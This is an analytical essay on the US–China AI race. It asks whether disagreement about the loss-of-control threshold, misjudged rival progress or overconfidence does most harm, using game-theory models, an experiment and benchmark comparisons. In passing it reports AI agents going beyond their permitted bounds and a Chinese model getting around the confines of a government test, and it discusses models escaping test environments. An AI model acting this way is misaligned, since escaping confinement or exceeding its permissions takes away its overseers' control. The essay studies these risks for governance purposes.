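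Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific, but about other dangers. In May he announced a planned US–Chinese protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). In November he said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs. A government can want both measures and still believe that it will never lose control of its own systems.

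Washington has also made the discussion harder by changing its vocabulary. In September Trump decided that his administration would call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". An order of 29 September gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition of the term, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). China's foreign ministry did not adopt the wording but said that it "respects" it, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. The change leaves diplomats without the obvious term for the level at which AI becomes too capable to control.

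The developers place the danger much closer than the president does. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of AI that improves itself without limits, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in an essay reported by Nakanune.ru's *OpenAI Calls for Limits on the Development of "Superintelligent" AI* (2026), proposing limits on how far AI may surpass humans and saying that even an AI loyal to humanity could become uncontrollable. OpenAI had already paused tests of powerful models in September because it had trouble monitoring them. A company gives something up when it pauses tests, so a pause is better evidence of sincere fear than an essay is, though it isn't evidence of what the company's government believes.

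On this record, the widest gap over the threshold in 2026 is between the American government and American developers. The two governments are closer to each other, since neither has been willing to slow down. This counts against the claim that disagreement does the harm. Two states that both put the threshold at 160 would agree about it and still both go ahead. Disagreement over the threshold prevents restraint only if one of the rivals would otherwise have held back, and in 2026 it is not clear that either would have.

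### What the published lines measure

Official documents and individual proposals on both sides contain thresholds that a system should not cross, or should not cross without extra scrutiny, but these thresholds measure different things.

| Who drew the line | What puts a system over it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| TC260, a Chinese standards committee | Training with roughly 10²⁶ calculations | A separate tier for advanced systems |
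| Great American AI Act, a draft bill | A comparable amount of calculation | The system is among the most powerful that the bill would regulate |
| Altman and Brockman | Surpassing humans by more than a set amount | No further advance until safeguards work |
| Gao Wen | The system might exceed its design or change its own goals | Restrictions on that system |

The amount of calculation used in training helps a regulator choose which systems to examine, but it doesn't show whether any of them is dangerous. The Chinese committee and the American bill come close to the same number for this amount, and GCSP's article treats this as a sign of growing consensus. But two governments could both examine every system above 10²⁶ calculations and still reach opposite conclusions about each one. The number will also become outdated, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of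 calculation.

Altman and Brockman measure capability itself. They suggest doing so partly with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text or other data. Of the four lines, theirs is the closest to a danger threshold in the sense used here, except that each improvement in safeguards allows a higher limit.

Like Gao, the engineer Fang Binxing bases his line on what a system might do, but he draws it in more detail. Xiao (2026), in *How to Draw Boundaries for Agents*, reports his four rules. An AI may plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals, and may improve itself but not approve its own upgrades. It may use resources but not set up a self-driven loop of expansion, and may use tools but not widen its own permissions. Such rules let a state forbid something without knowing how capable a system must be to be dangerous. Their weakness is that a sufficiently capable system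 might break them before anyone could intervene. Read literally, they may also apply sooner than Gao's talk of development first suggests. OpenAI's agents went beyond their permitted bounds in July, and CNA reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the confines of a British government test the following month.

The two sides' published positions are easiest to compare on cyber-attack capability. In the United States, an order that Trump signed in June sets out a voluntary scheme, centred on cybersecurity, for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. On the Chinese side, a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, requires tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release. Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, has asked for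 particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Both sides therefore want to test for dangerous cyber skills before the public can use a model, but rivals with different danger thresholds would disagree about which test results should stop a release.

The two governments can also fear the same skill for different reasons. In his essay, Chen Yixin named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He was concerned there about the threat from advanced American models, which gives China as much reason to catch up as to stop.

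### If no single line exists

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, doubts that it makes sense to look for a line between safe and unsafe AI. He argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw one clearly. According to a summary by the Korean journalist Choi Heon-gyu, Liu made a proposal at the end of September 2026, just after the two presidents had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. He wants to replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the strength of the response as the risk changes. The two countries would need common terms and standards for judging risk, but they would not need to share their technology or adopt the same industrial policy.

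There is good reason to think that no single level of capability marks where danger begins. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarised in Lianhe Zaobao's *Will AI Go Out of Control and Destroy Humanity?*, describes the risk as depending on what a system can do, how inclined it is to act against people's wishes, and how much its surroundings let it do. The same model is more dangerous with network access and passwords than without them.

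The threshold view largely holds even if danger rises gradually. Suppose the true risk follows a cumulative bell curve, reaching 50 percent at some midpoint, with most of the climb within 15 points on either side. A state whose estimate of the midpoint has a spread of 20 can combine the two widths as it would independent uncertainties, which gives a spread of 25, because 20² + 15² = 25². If it puts the midpoint at 100, it would give a system at 80 a 21 percent chance of causing a loss of control, up from 16 percent with a sharp threshold. If it puts the midpoint at 160, the chance is 0.07 percent. With a cut-off of 9.1 percent, a state that puts the midpoint at 100 would stop at about 67, and one that puts it at 160 would stop at about 127, so the two would still disagree by 60 points about where to stop.

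If danger rises gradually, the claim that nobody can know better until it is too late is weaker. A system at 80 would fail about 9 percent of the time if the midpoint is at 100, but only about one time in 20 million if it is at 160. Even one genuine failure would therefore be powerful evidence against the estimate of 160. With a sharp threshold at 100, a system at 80 would give no warning.

Deciding what counts as a failure is difficult. Zhong Yan took the attack on Hugging Face as proof that American methods let AI get out of control. Lianhe Zaobao's article treats it as a warning, but one still far from a situation where humans could not regain control. A government that treats such an event as an ordinary cybersecurity matter learns nothing from it about the danger threshold. Liu seems to see this, because he wants the two countries to share standards, including one for which kinds of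 model behaviour count as a security incident.

Liu also wants them to agree on when autonomy becomes dangerous and when developers should slow or stop training. Both questions require a threshold. A graded system may start with more monitoring and move on to tighter limits, but at some stage it has to require developers to stop, and a state that expects danger at 160 will want that stage much later than one that expects it at 100. Liu's scheme has the advantage that the rivals could begin with the lower steps, where a wrong decision would do little harm, before settling the last one. Altman and Brockman's rising limits are similar, but they make each new level depend on proof that the safeguards work, while in Liu's scheme, as Choi reports it, the response depends on the level of risk.

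### Whether the experts already agree

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" and that the difference lies in "how risks are framed and prioritised". If he is right, the disagreement this case rests on may be mostly about presentation.

Some evidence supports him. In April 2026 leading scientists from China and the West met in London and signed a joint statement. They included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, reports the statement's warning that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyber attack within a year. Such a precise shared judgement about when a danger will arrive is rare.

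But that danger was people misusing AI. GCSP's article likewise finds that governments agree on four risks, but it describes one of them, systems that their operators can't control, as the most debated and the hardest to define. The experts who agree may also be unusual, since scientists who attend a dialogue on AI safety are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Gao and Zeng, both prominent Chinese figures, give opposite advice on whether to slow down.

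Tse distinguishes the risks themselves from their priority, but a difference in priority can reflect a disagreement over the threshold, because people often rank a danger low when they think it is far off. An American and a Chinese expert could both list loss of control as a risk but disagree on the threshold, with one expecting it in the next generation of systems and the other in the distant future. Tse's remark still weakens one version of the case, which holds that the Chinese side has no concept of the danger and so cannot be persuaded. The regulator's frameworks and the article in *Qiushi* show that it has the concept, though neither government has said at what level of capability it would stop.

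## The case that misjudging the rival's progress does most harm

Governments that race nearly always say who is ahead but rarely say where they think the danger threshold is. The United States built the first atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt of that possibility, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail (quoted in Emery-Xu et al.). In September 2026, Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for rejecting brakes on AI. If beliefs about the rival decide whether states race, mistakes in those beliefs could do more harm than disagreement over a threshold that neither government has named.

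Such mistakes are easy to make because a developer's most advanced system may be unreleased, and foreign governments learn little about unreleased systems. Under Trump's voluntary scheme, the US government can see some American models before release, but it can evaluate most Chinese models only after release.

States also mislead each other on purpose. A weak state may exaggerate its progress so that its rival gives up, and a strong one may hide its progress so that its rival doesn't speed up. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, did not set off a race because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were.

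### One error with two effects

Suppose two rivals are both in the reference case used above, with their next systems at 80, the threshold estimated at 100 and a 16 percent chance of crossing. One state then wrongly concludes that its rival's next system will be at 100. The state now sees no margin between that system and the threshold, so it puts the chance that the rival will lose control at 50 percent. It also believes the rival is 20 points ahead, although the two are level. This one mistake gives the state more reason both to fear an accident abroad and to try to catch up.

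A frightened state should value a joint halt more, because the halt would now remove a 50 percent danger instead of a 16 percent one. But the state may still refuse, because a halt at present positions would also make the rival's imagined lead permanent.

If the state expects the rival to go ahead anyway, the mistake also removes the state's reason to hold back alone. It thinks its own system is the less capable one, and the less capable system can't cross a shared threshold unless the more capable one does too. The state therefore believes that its system adds nothing to the chance that somebody loses control. It would believe the same if its system were at 90, or even at 100, where it would have caught up completely.

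The rival is actually at 80. When the state builds a system at 100, the chance that anyone loses control rises from 16 to 50 percent, and the state has caused the whole increase. The rival is now really 20 points behind, so it can follow the same reasoning and this time be right. Once both have advanced, an inspector would find two systems at 100 and no sign that the race began with a mistake.

This calculation assumes that two losses of control are no worse than one and that haste does not lower anyone's threshold. If haste does lower it, hurrying adds to the danger even when the state has estimated the rival's progress correctly.

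Underestimating the rival has the opposite effects. A state that puts its rival at 60 instead of 80 estimates a 2.3 percent chance of the rival losing control and thinks it leads by 20 points. It has little reason to press for talks or share safety research, and it may plan to use its lead for safety work that it has no time to do. Complacency can be harmless for a while, since a state that feels ahead need not hurry. The danger comes when it suddenly learns the truth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme before October 1957, and President Eisenhower gave speed little priority in the American programme. He reversed that decision after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. An American attempt failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik.

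### The missile gap

The best-known overestimate of a rival concerns intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

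Khrushchev wanted the Americans to feel so far behind that they would give up and accept Soviet demands. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the plan failed because he offered no proof. The Americans believed they were weak but could not tell how weak, so they took risks to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shown its real capabilities.

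It is hard to know whether they are right, because the American arsenal grew about 25-fold after Washington found out that it was ahead. The mistake may have started a programme that nobody then wanted to stop, or the United States might have built the missiles anyway. The missile gap also illustrates only one of the two effects. It shows how an imagined lead can drive a race, but not what happens when the leader's progress also looks like a shared danger, because American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would use its missiles, not that it would lose control of them.

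### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race when they can see exactly where their rival is. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players also earned 1 unit each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe one earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

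Winners and players who tied then faced a chance of losing everything they had earned in the race. That chance grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 60 percent chance of losing everything, and one who had chosen it half the time had a 30 percent chance.

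From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. The figure was 64 percent in the group with the lowest maximum risk and about 56 percent in each of the other two. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's general taste for risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so what they found about falling behind is exploratory.

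The finding is also less clear than the title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. In the most detailed analysis, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 57 percent of the time when one step behind and 43 percent when one step ahead. That result is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Part of the difficulty is that players who choose Unsafe move faster, so they tend to be ahead because of risks they have already taken.

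The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. In the same version of the analysis, for players who had chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. If governments behave like this, a false belief that the rival is cutting corners could do more harm than a false belief about its progress.

Several features of the game make it hard to apply the results to states. The risk was private, so one player's setback did not harm the other, and there was no shared danger to restrain either player. A losing player also risked less by choosing Unsafe, because only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback. Unsafe development paid more in every round, apart from its effect on the race. Players also saw each other's true positions, so nobody misjudged a rival's progress. The experiment can suggest how a state that believes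 it is behind might act, but not how readily a state would act on a doubtful report that it is behind.

### When knowing the rival's position makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when both sides can see each other's capabilities, even though this should prevent mistakes about the rival. In their model, a team's score is its capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, minus the level of safety it chooses, and the highest score always wins. The other main quantity is enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards them as equally bad.

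Suppose that enmity is 1 and both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability. To win, the laggard must choose a level of safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chose 0.9, the laggard would choose just under 0.7, because a 70 percent chance of a safe win is better than certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its level to 0.2, since the laggard cannot go below zero. The leader then wins, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster. If it were ahead by 0.8, it could choose 0.8, and the risk would be 20 percent. In general, the winner's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

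The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that doesn't even know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would put it ahead, so it has less reason to try. But a government knows roughly what its own laboratories can do, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Learning the rival's capability raises the risk in the top two rows and lowers it in the bottom one.

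A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. It can then win only if its rival's capability is also low, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. When teams know both capabilities, the winner takes large risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this model but add luck. A higher score makes a state more likely to win without guaranteeing it, and a quantity called decisiveness sets how much a small difference in scores matters. If two states have equal scores and one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52 percent at a decisiveness of 1, to 65 percent at 6, and to more than 99 percent at 50. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case, in which any advantage guarantees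 a win.

When luck has more influence on who wins, evenly matched rivals have less to gain from cutting corners, so they stop. A state that can see it is far behind also has little reason to gamble. Revealing capabilities therefore usually lowers the risk in this model. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity set at 0.9, open capabilities are safer than secret ones below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) describe the exception in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* as a highly rivalrous race in which a state that cuts corners is almost certain to win.

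A large prize does not by itself make a race decisive. A state could expect superintelligence to settle the balance of power for good and still think that luck will determine who builds it. Whether the United States and China are in a decisive race depends on what one believes about how AI will advance. If AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few weeks could grow quickly, and small advantages would matter much more. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar change in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and it spent far more money to speed it up. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a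 race, but secrecy is safer near the end.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In a version where the loser's system can also add to the danger, which fits AI better, both states invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while its rival gets part of the benefit.

In both models, states may be ignorant but they are not systematically wrong, because they all know the true range from which capabilities are drawn. Suppose that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. If the leader knew this, it would choose a safety level of 0.6 and run a 40 percent risk. If it overestimates its rival and thinks it is ahead by only 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which doubles the risk to 80 percent without making it any more likely to win.

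The opposite mistake, underestimating the rival, is less harmful to the world. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 but believes its lead is 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the laggard realises this, it can win with a level just under 0.4, so the risk is about 60 percent, instead of the 80 percent if both knew the true gap. By this reasoning, a state's advisers have a motive to overestimate the rival, because they will be blamed if it wins, while everyone shares the extra danger from an overestimate.

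A big enough overestimate of a rival's lead could also end a race, by persuading a state that would otherwise gamble to give up. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard far behind its rival has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it waits instead of deploying a risky technology. A laggard that is nearer the leader and regards it as a bitter enemy gambles, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Khrushchev hoped to make his rival give up this way, but the tactic is unlikely to work on the United States or China, since each has the money to keep trying and neither has accepted that the other will win.

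### What a lag in months measures

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that this lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The estimate is based on an index that combines each model's results on many tests into one score. Every model that has topped the index since 2023 is American.

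CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. It used nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored the results with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's scores imply that the best American model tested, GPT-5.5, would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

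DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only about two months. The difference comes mostly from which tests each side chose. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both score 96 percent on one university mathematics contest. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scores 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scores 78 percent. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so there is reason to trust the unpublished test more. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. But CAISI is not neutral, since its duties include assessing what its parent agency, NIST, calls "adversary AI systems".

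These estimates also go out of date quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. An independent index ranked it third in the world, behind two American models. Observers again disagreed about how far behind China was.

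A six-month difference between two estimates of the rival's lag could decide whether a government thinks it has time for caution. American developers could spend three months on safety work and still be ahead if the lag is eight months, but not if it is two.

CAISI compares publicly available models, which may hide a larger error. Suppose the public lag is seven months, American developers keep their best systems private for six months before release, and Chinese developers keep theirs private for one. The real lag is then 12 months. If the Chinese developers wait six months and the Americans wait one, the real lag is two months. Nobody outside the laboratories can be sure which case is closer to the truth.

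Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not show how far either side is from the danger threshold. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lag of seven months equals about 8 points. If the threshold is 8 points above the best American model, the United States will reach it in about seven months and China in about 14. If it is 42 points above, the United States will reach it in about three years and China, with the same lag, in about three years and seven months.

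The conversion from months to points is also rough. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best private ones by an average of four months. At 14 points a year, four months of progress is less than 5 points, but the average gap in scores was 8. This comparison is between open and private models, not China and the United States, but it shows that treating a month of progress as a fixed number of points can be misleading.

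General scores may not reflect the danger at all if loss of control depends on particular skills. DeepSeek V4 is close to the best American models in mathematics but well behind them in long software tasks. If an AI escapes by breaking into other computers, the software gap matters more, and a government can learn little from an average across all subjects about when either country's systems could escape this way.

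### Whether the harm is temporary

The main objection to this case is that a rival's position is the easiest of the three estimates to check. A government can test a foreign model as soon as it comes out, but it has no such test for the danger threshold. Because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, CAISI could run V4 on computers it chose. Inspection could reduce the remaining doubt about unreleased systems. A mistake that evidence can correct seems less serious than one that may go uncorrected until it is too late.

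The missile gap shows that a temporary mistake can have lasting effects. The mistake lasted about four years, but the arsenal the United States had begun to build kept growing after it ended. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, notes that the Manhattan Project also kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Programmes that begin because of a rival acquire budgets, staff and other purposes. At the rate Epoch AI reports, four years of progress would raise the best AI systems' scores by 56 points, seven times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

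Inspection may not calm the rivals either. If it shows that they are closer together than they thought, the models predict that they may cut corners on safety to win, at least when small advantages are decisive. And if a state has exaggerated its strength in the past, others may not believe it when it tells the truth.

The objection is stronger if the danger is still far away. Suppose again that the threshold is 100 with a spread of 20. If a rival's system is at 40 and a state thinks it is at 60, the state's estimate of the chance of crossing the threshold rises only from 0.13 to 2.3 percent, and the state has time to find its mistake. If the system is at 80 and the state thinks it is at 100, the same 20-point mistake raises the estimate from 16 to 50 percent, and the state has less time to find it if the next system is already in training.

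The recorded disagreement between the United States and China about their relative positions in 2026 is modest. DeepSeek's own figures put the Chinese model two months behind, and CAISI's put it eight months behind. Either government could want to race without badly misjudging the other's progress, since a leader can race to stay ahead and a laggard to catch up. Better intelligence would correct an imagined lead, but it would not by itself persuade either state that the distance to the threshold matters more than who is ahead.

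## The case that confident disagreement does most harm

On this view, two rivals can disagree about where danger begins and both still hold back. Their disagreement breaks that restraint only when the more hopeful state is too confident in its own estimate to accept that the other's could be right.

Suppose state A puts the danger threshold at 75 and state B puts it at 100, and each expects its next system to be at 80. Both use the same 9.1 percent cut-off as above.

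| A's spread | B's spread | Chance of crossing, as A sees it | Chance of crossing, as B sees it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 84% | 0.003% | B goes ahead |
| 20 | 5 | 60% | 0.003% | B goes ahead |
| 5 | 20 | 84% | 16% | Both hold back |
| 20 | 20 | 60% | 16% | Both hold back |

The best estimates are the same in every row, and B's decision changes only with B's own spread. At a spread of 5, B puts the chance that the threshold is as low as A thinks at about one in 3.5 million. At a spread of 20, B puts it at 11 percent, which is enough to stop B. The harm comes from overconfidence by B, the more hopeful state. A's confidence makes no difference, because A's best estimate already puts the system past the threshold.

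B doesn't have to adopt A's estimate to hold back. It holds back if it keeps its spread of 5 but allows an 11 percent chance that A is right, because it then sees a crossing risk of just over 9.1 percent (11 percent of 84 percent).

Averaging the two states' estimates could make things worse. If both states claim a spread of 5 and combine their estimates like two independent measurements, they get a threshold of 87.5 with a spread of about 3.5. The chance of crossing it is then 1.7 percent, so B still goes ahead and A now joins it. If each admits a spread of 20, the same method gives a 30 percent chance and both hold back.

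The size of the gap is a reason to doubt the narrow spreads. If two states could measure the same threshold to within a spread of 5, with independent errors, their estimates would differ by 25 points or more only about once in 2,500 tries. With spreads of 20, a gap that large would occur 38 percent of the time. B can calculate this too, and it should conclude that at least one of the two governments is much less accurate than it thinks.

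We can restate much of the earlier case about the threshold in these terms. At a cut-off of 9.1 percent, a state holds back once its spread is more than about three-quarters of its estimated margin. The unworried state that put the threshold at 160 would therefore hold back if its spread were 60 instead of 20. But a spread of 60 means taking seriously any threshold from about 40 to 280, and few governments would admit to being that uncertain. When the best estimates are that far apart, it seems unfair to blame the harm on confidence alone.

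Experience with safe systems can also break restraint between two states that are unsure where the threshold is. Suppose both have run systems at 75 without harm, so they can rule out a lower threshold. With a spread of 20, B's estimate of the risk at 80 falls from 16 to 5.9 percent and it goes ahead, while A still estimates the risk at 20 percent and holds back. If the last safe system had been at 60, B would estimate the risk at 14 percent and hold back too. The claim that only overconfidence breaks restraint is therefore more convincing for a big jump in capability than for a series of small steps.

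### Why discussion may not settle it

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that A and B must give an event the same probability if they have the same priors, meaning the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence, and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. For that, each must know both probabilities, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that they know them, and so on without end.

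To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A sees a 60 percent chance that a system at 80 would cross the threshold, and that B sees a 16 percent chance. A's figure is 60 percent in every situation that their common knowledge leaves possible, whatever A has privately learned, so the chance across all those situations together is 60 percent. By the same reasoning from B's figure, it is 16 percent. A and B cannot reach these two different results if they began with the same priors.

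Aumann illustrates the result with a coin that may be biased. Two people start out treating every degree of bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the one who gets tails puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimate to one half.

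But somebody who tosses the coin four times and gets three heads also ends up at two-thirds. If neither knows how often the other has tossed, neither can tell whether the other's estimate rests on one toss or many, and each may give more weight to their own estimate. Aumann's theorem implies that they will still agree eventually if they keep exchanging revised figures. A and B have the same difficulty when they exchange only their best estimates of the threshold. B can't tell whether A's 75 comes from years of experiments or from one worrying incident.

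Econlib, an economics website, quotes Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson's point that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". That summary may not be much use to rival governments, for several reasons.

Rival states may not share priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who had always received the same information would have no basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann observes that people who respect each other still disagree heartily. This might count against Harsanyi's view, or it might mean that each person suspects the other of biased reasoning. If one official assumes that states can govern any technology and another assumes that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones, they could read the same test results and still disagree widely about the danger.

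Common knowledge is harder still to achieve, because accurate intelligence about the other side's estimate doesn't create it. Aumann shows this with four equally likely situations and an event that happens only in the first and the fourth. Person A learns whether the true situation is among the first two or the last two. Person B learns only whether it is the fourth. If it is the first, A puts the chance of the event at one half and B puts it at one third. Each knows the other's figure, but they still disagree, because B thinks A may not know B's figure. A government that learns its rival's private estimate from a spy is in much the same position, since the rival doesn't know that the government has learned it.

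Openly exchanging figures would fix this, but only, as Aumann says, if the two sides trust each other and have figures to exchange.

### The more hopeful of two estimates

A state can correct for some of its error without talking to its rival. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a case in which any of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but one judges that the benefits outweigh them and goes ahead, affecting the whole world. Even if every nation judged carefully and without bias, the one with the most favourable estimate decides the outcome.

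Bostrom and colleagues model a group of agents, none of them selfish. Each agent estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero. A single agent would wrongly act 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is 29 percent with two independent agents and about 50 percent with four. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the goods are worth, so a sensible bidder offers less.

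If two states' errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, the more optimistic estimate lies on average 0.56 spreads above the mean. With a spread of 20, that is 11 points. If B is about to go ahead while A, which could do the same, holds back, B should suspect that its estimate is the high one and lower it from 100 to about 89. If B keeps its spread at 20, its estimate of the risk then rises from 16 to 33 percent.

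The correction helps least where B is most confident, because a state that underestimates its own error will also underestimate how much to correct for it. At a spread of 5, the correction is less than 3 points, and B's estimate of the risk rises only from 0.003 to about 0.03 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues work out a related rule for when to act. They assume that the true values of possible actions are centred on zero and vary as much as the errors in the agents' estimates. Two agents then do best if each acts only when its estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. For four agents, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. The agents don't need to communicate to use these thresholds, so rivals that don't trust each other could in principle adopt them.

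There are three reasons to expect less from it in practice. The agents in the model all want what is best for everyone, whereas B would keep most of the gain from going ahead but share the loss with others. American and Chinese officials also read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap. If half of the variation in their errors comes from shared sources, the average correction falls from 0.56 to 0.40 spreads. Finally, A's restraint is evidence of danger only if A is holding back out of caution, rather than because it can't build the system yet.

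Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting the group decide, for example by majority vote, but two states can't outvote each other. They could agree that neither will go ahead unless both think it safe. The more pessimistic state would then decide, and it may block a safe project because it overestimates the danger. The paper compares this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. National laws don't solve the problem either, since the nation with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

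A common procedure has worked among scientists. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming. But the microbiologists were colleagues in one profession. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, another of the paper's examples, vowed in 1939 to tell nobody that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. After war broke out he told British colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

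### How firmly experts hold their views

Nobody has measured how wide a range either government would give for the danger threshold. Researchers have instead studied forecasters and AI experts, whose confidence is only a proxy for a government's because a president can ignore every expert or listen to only one.

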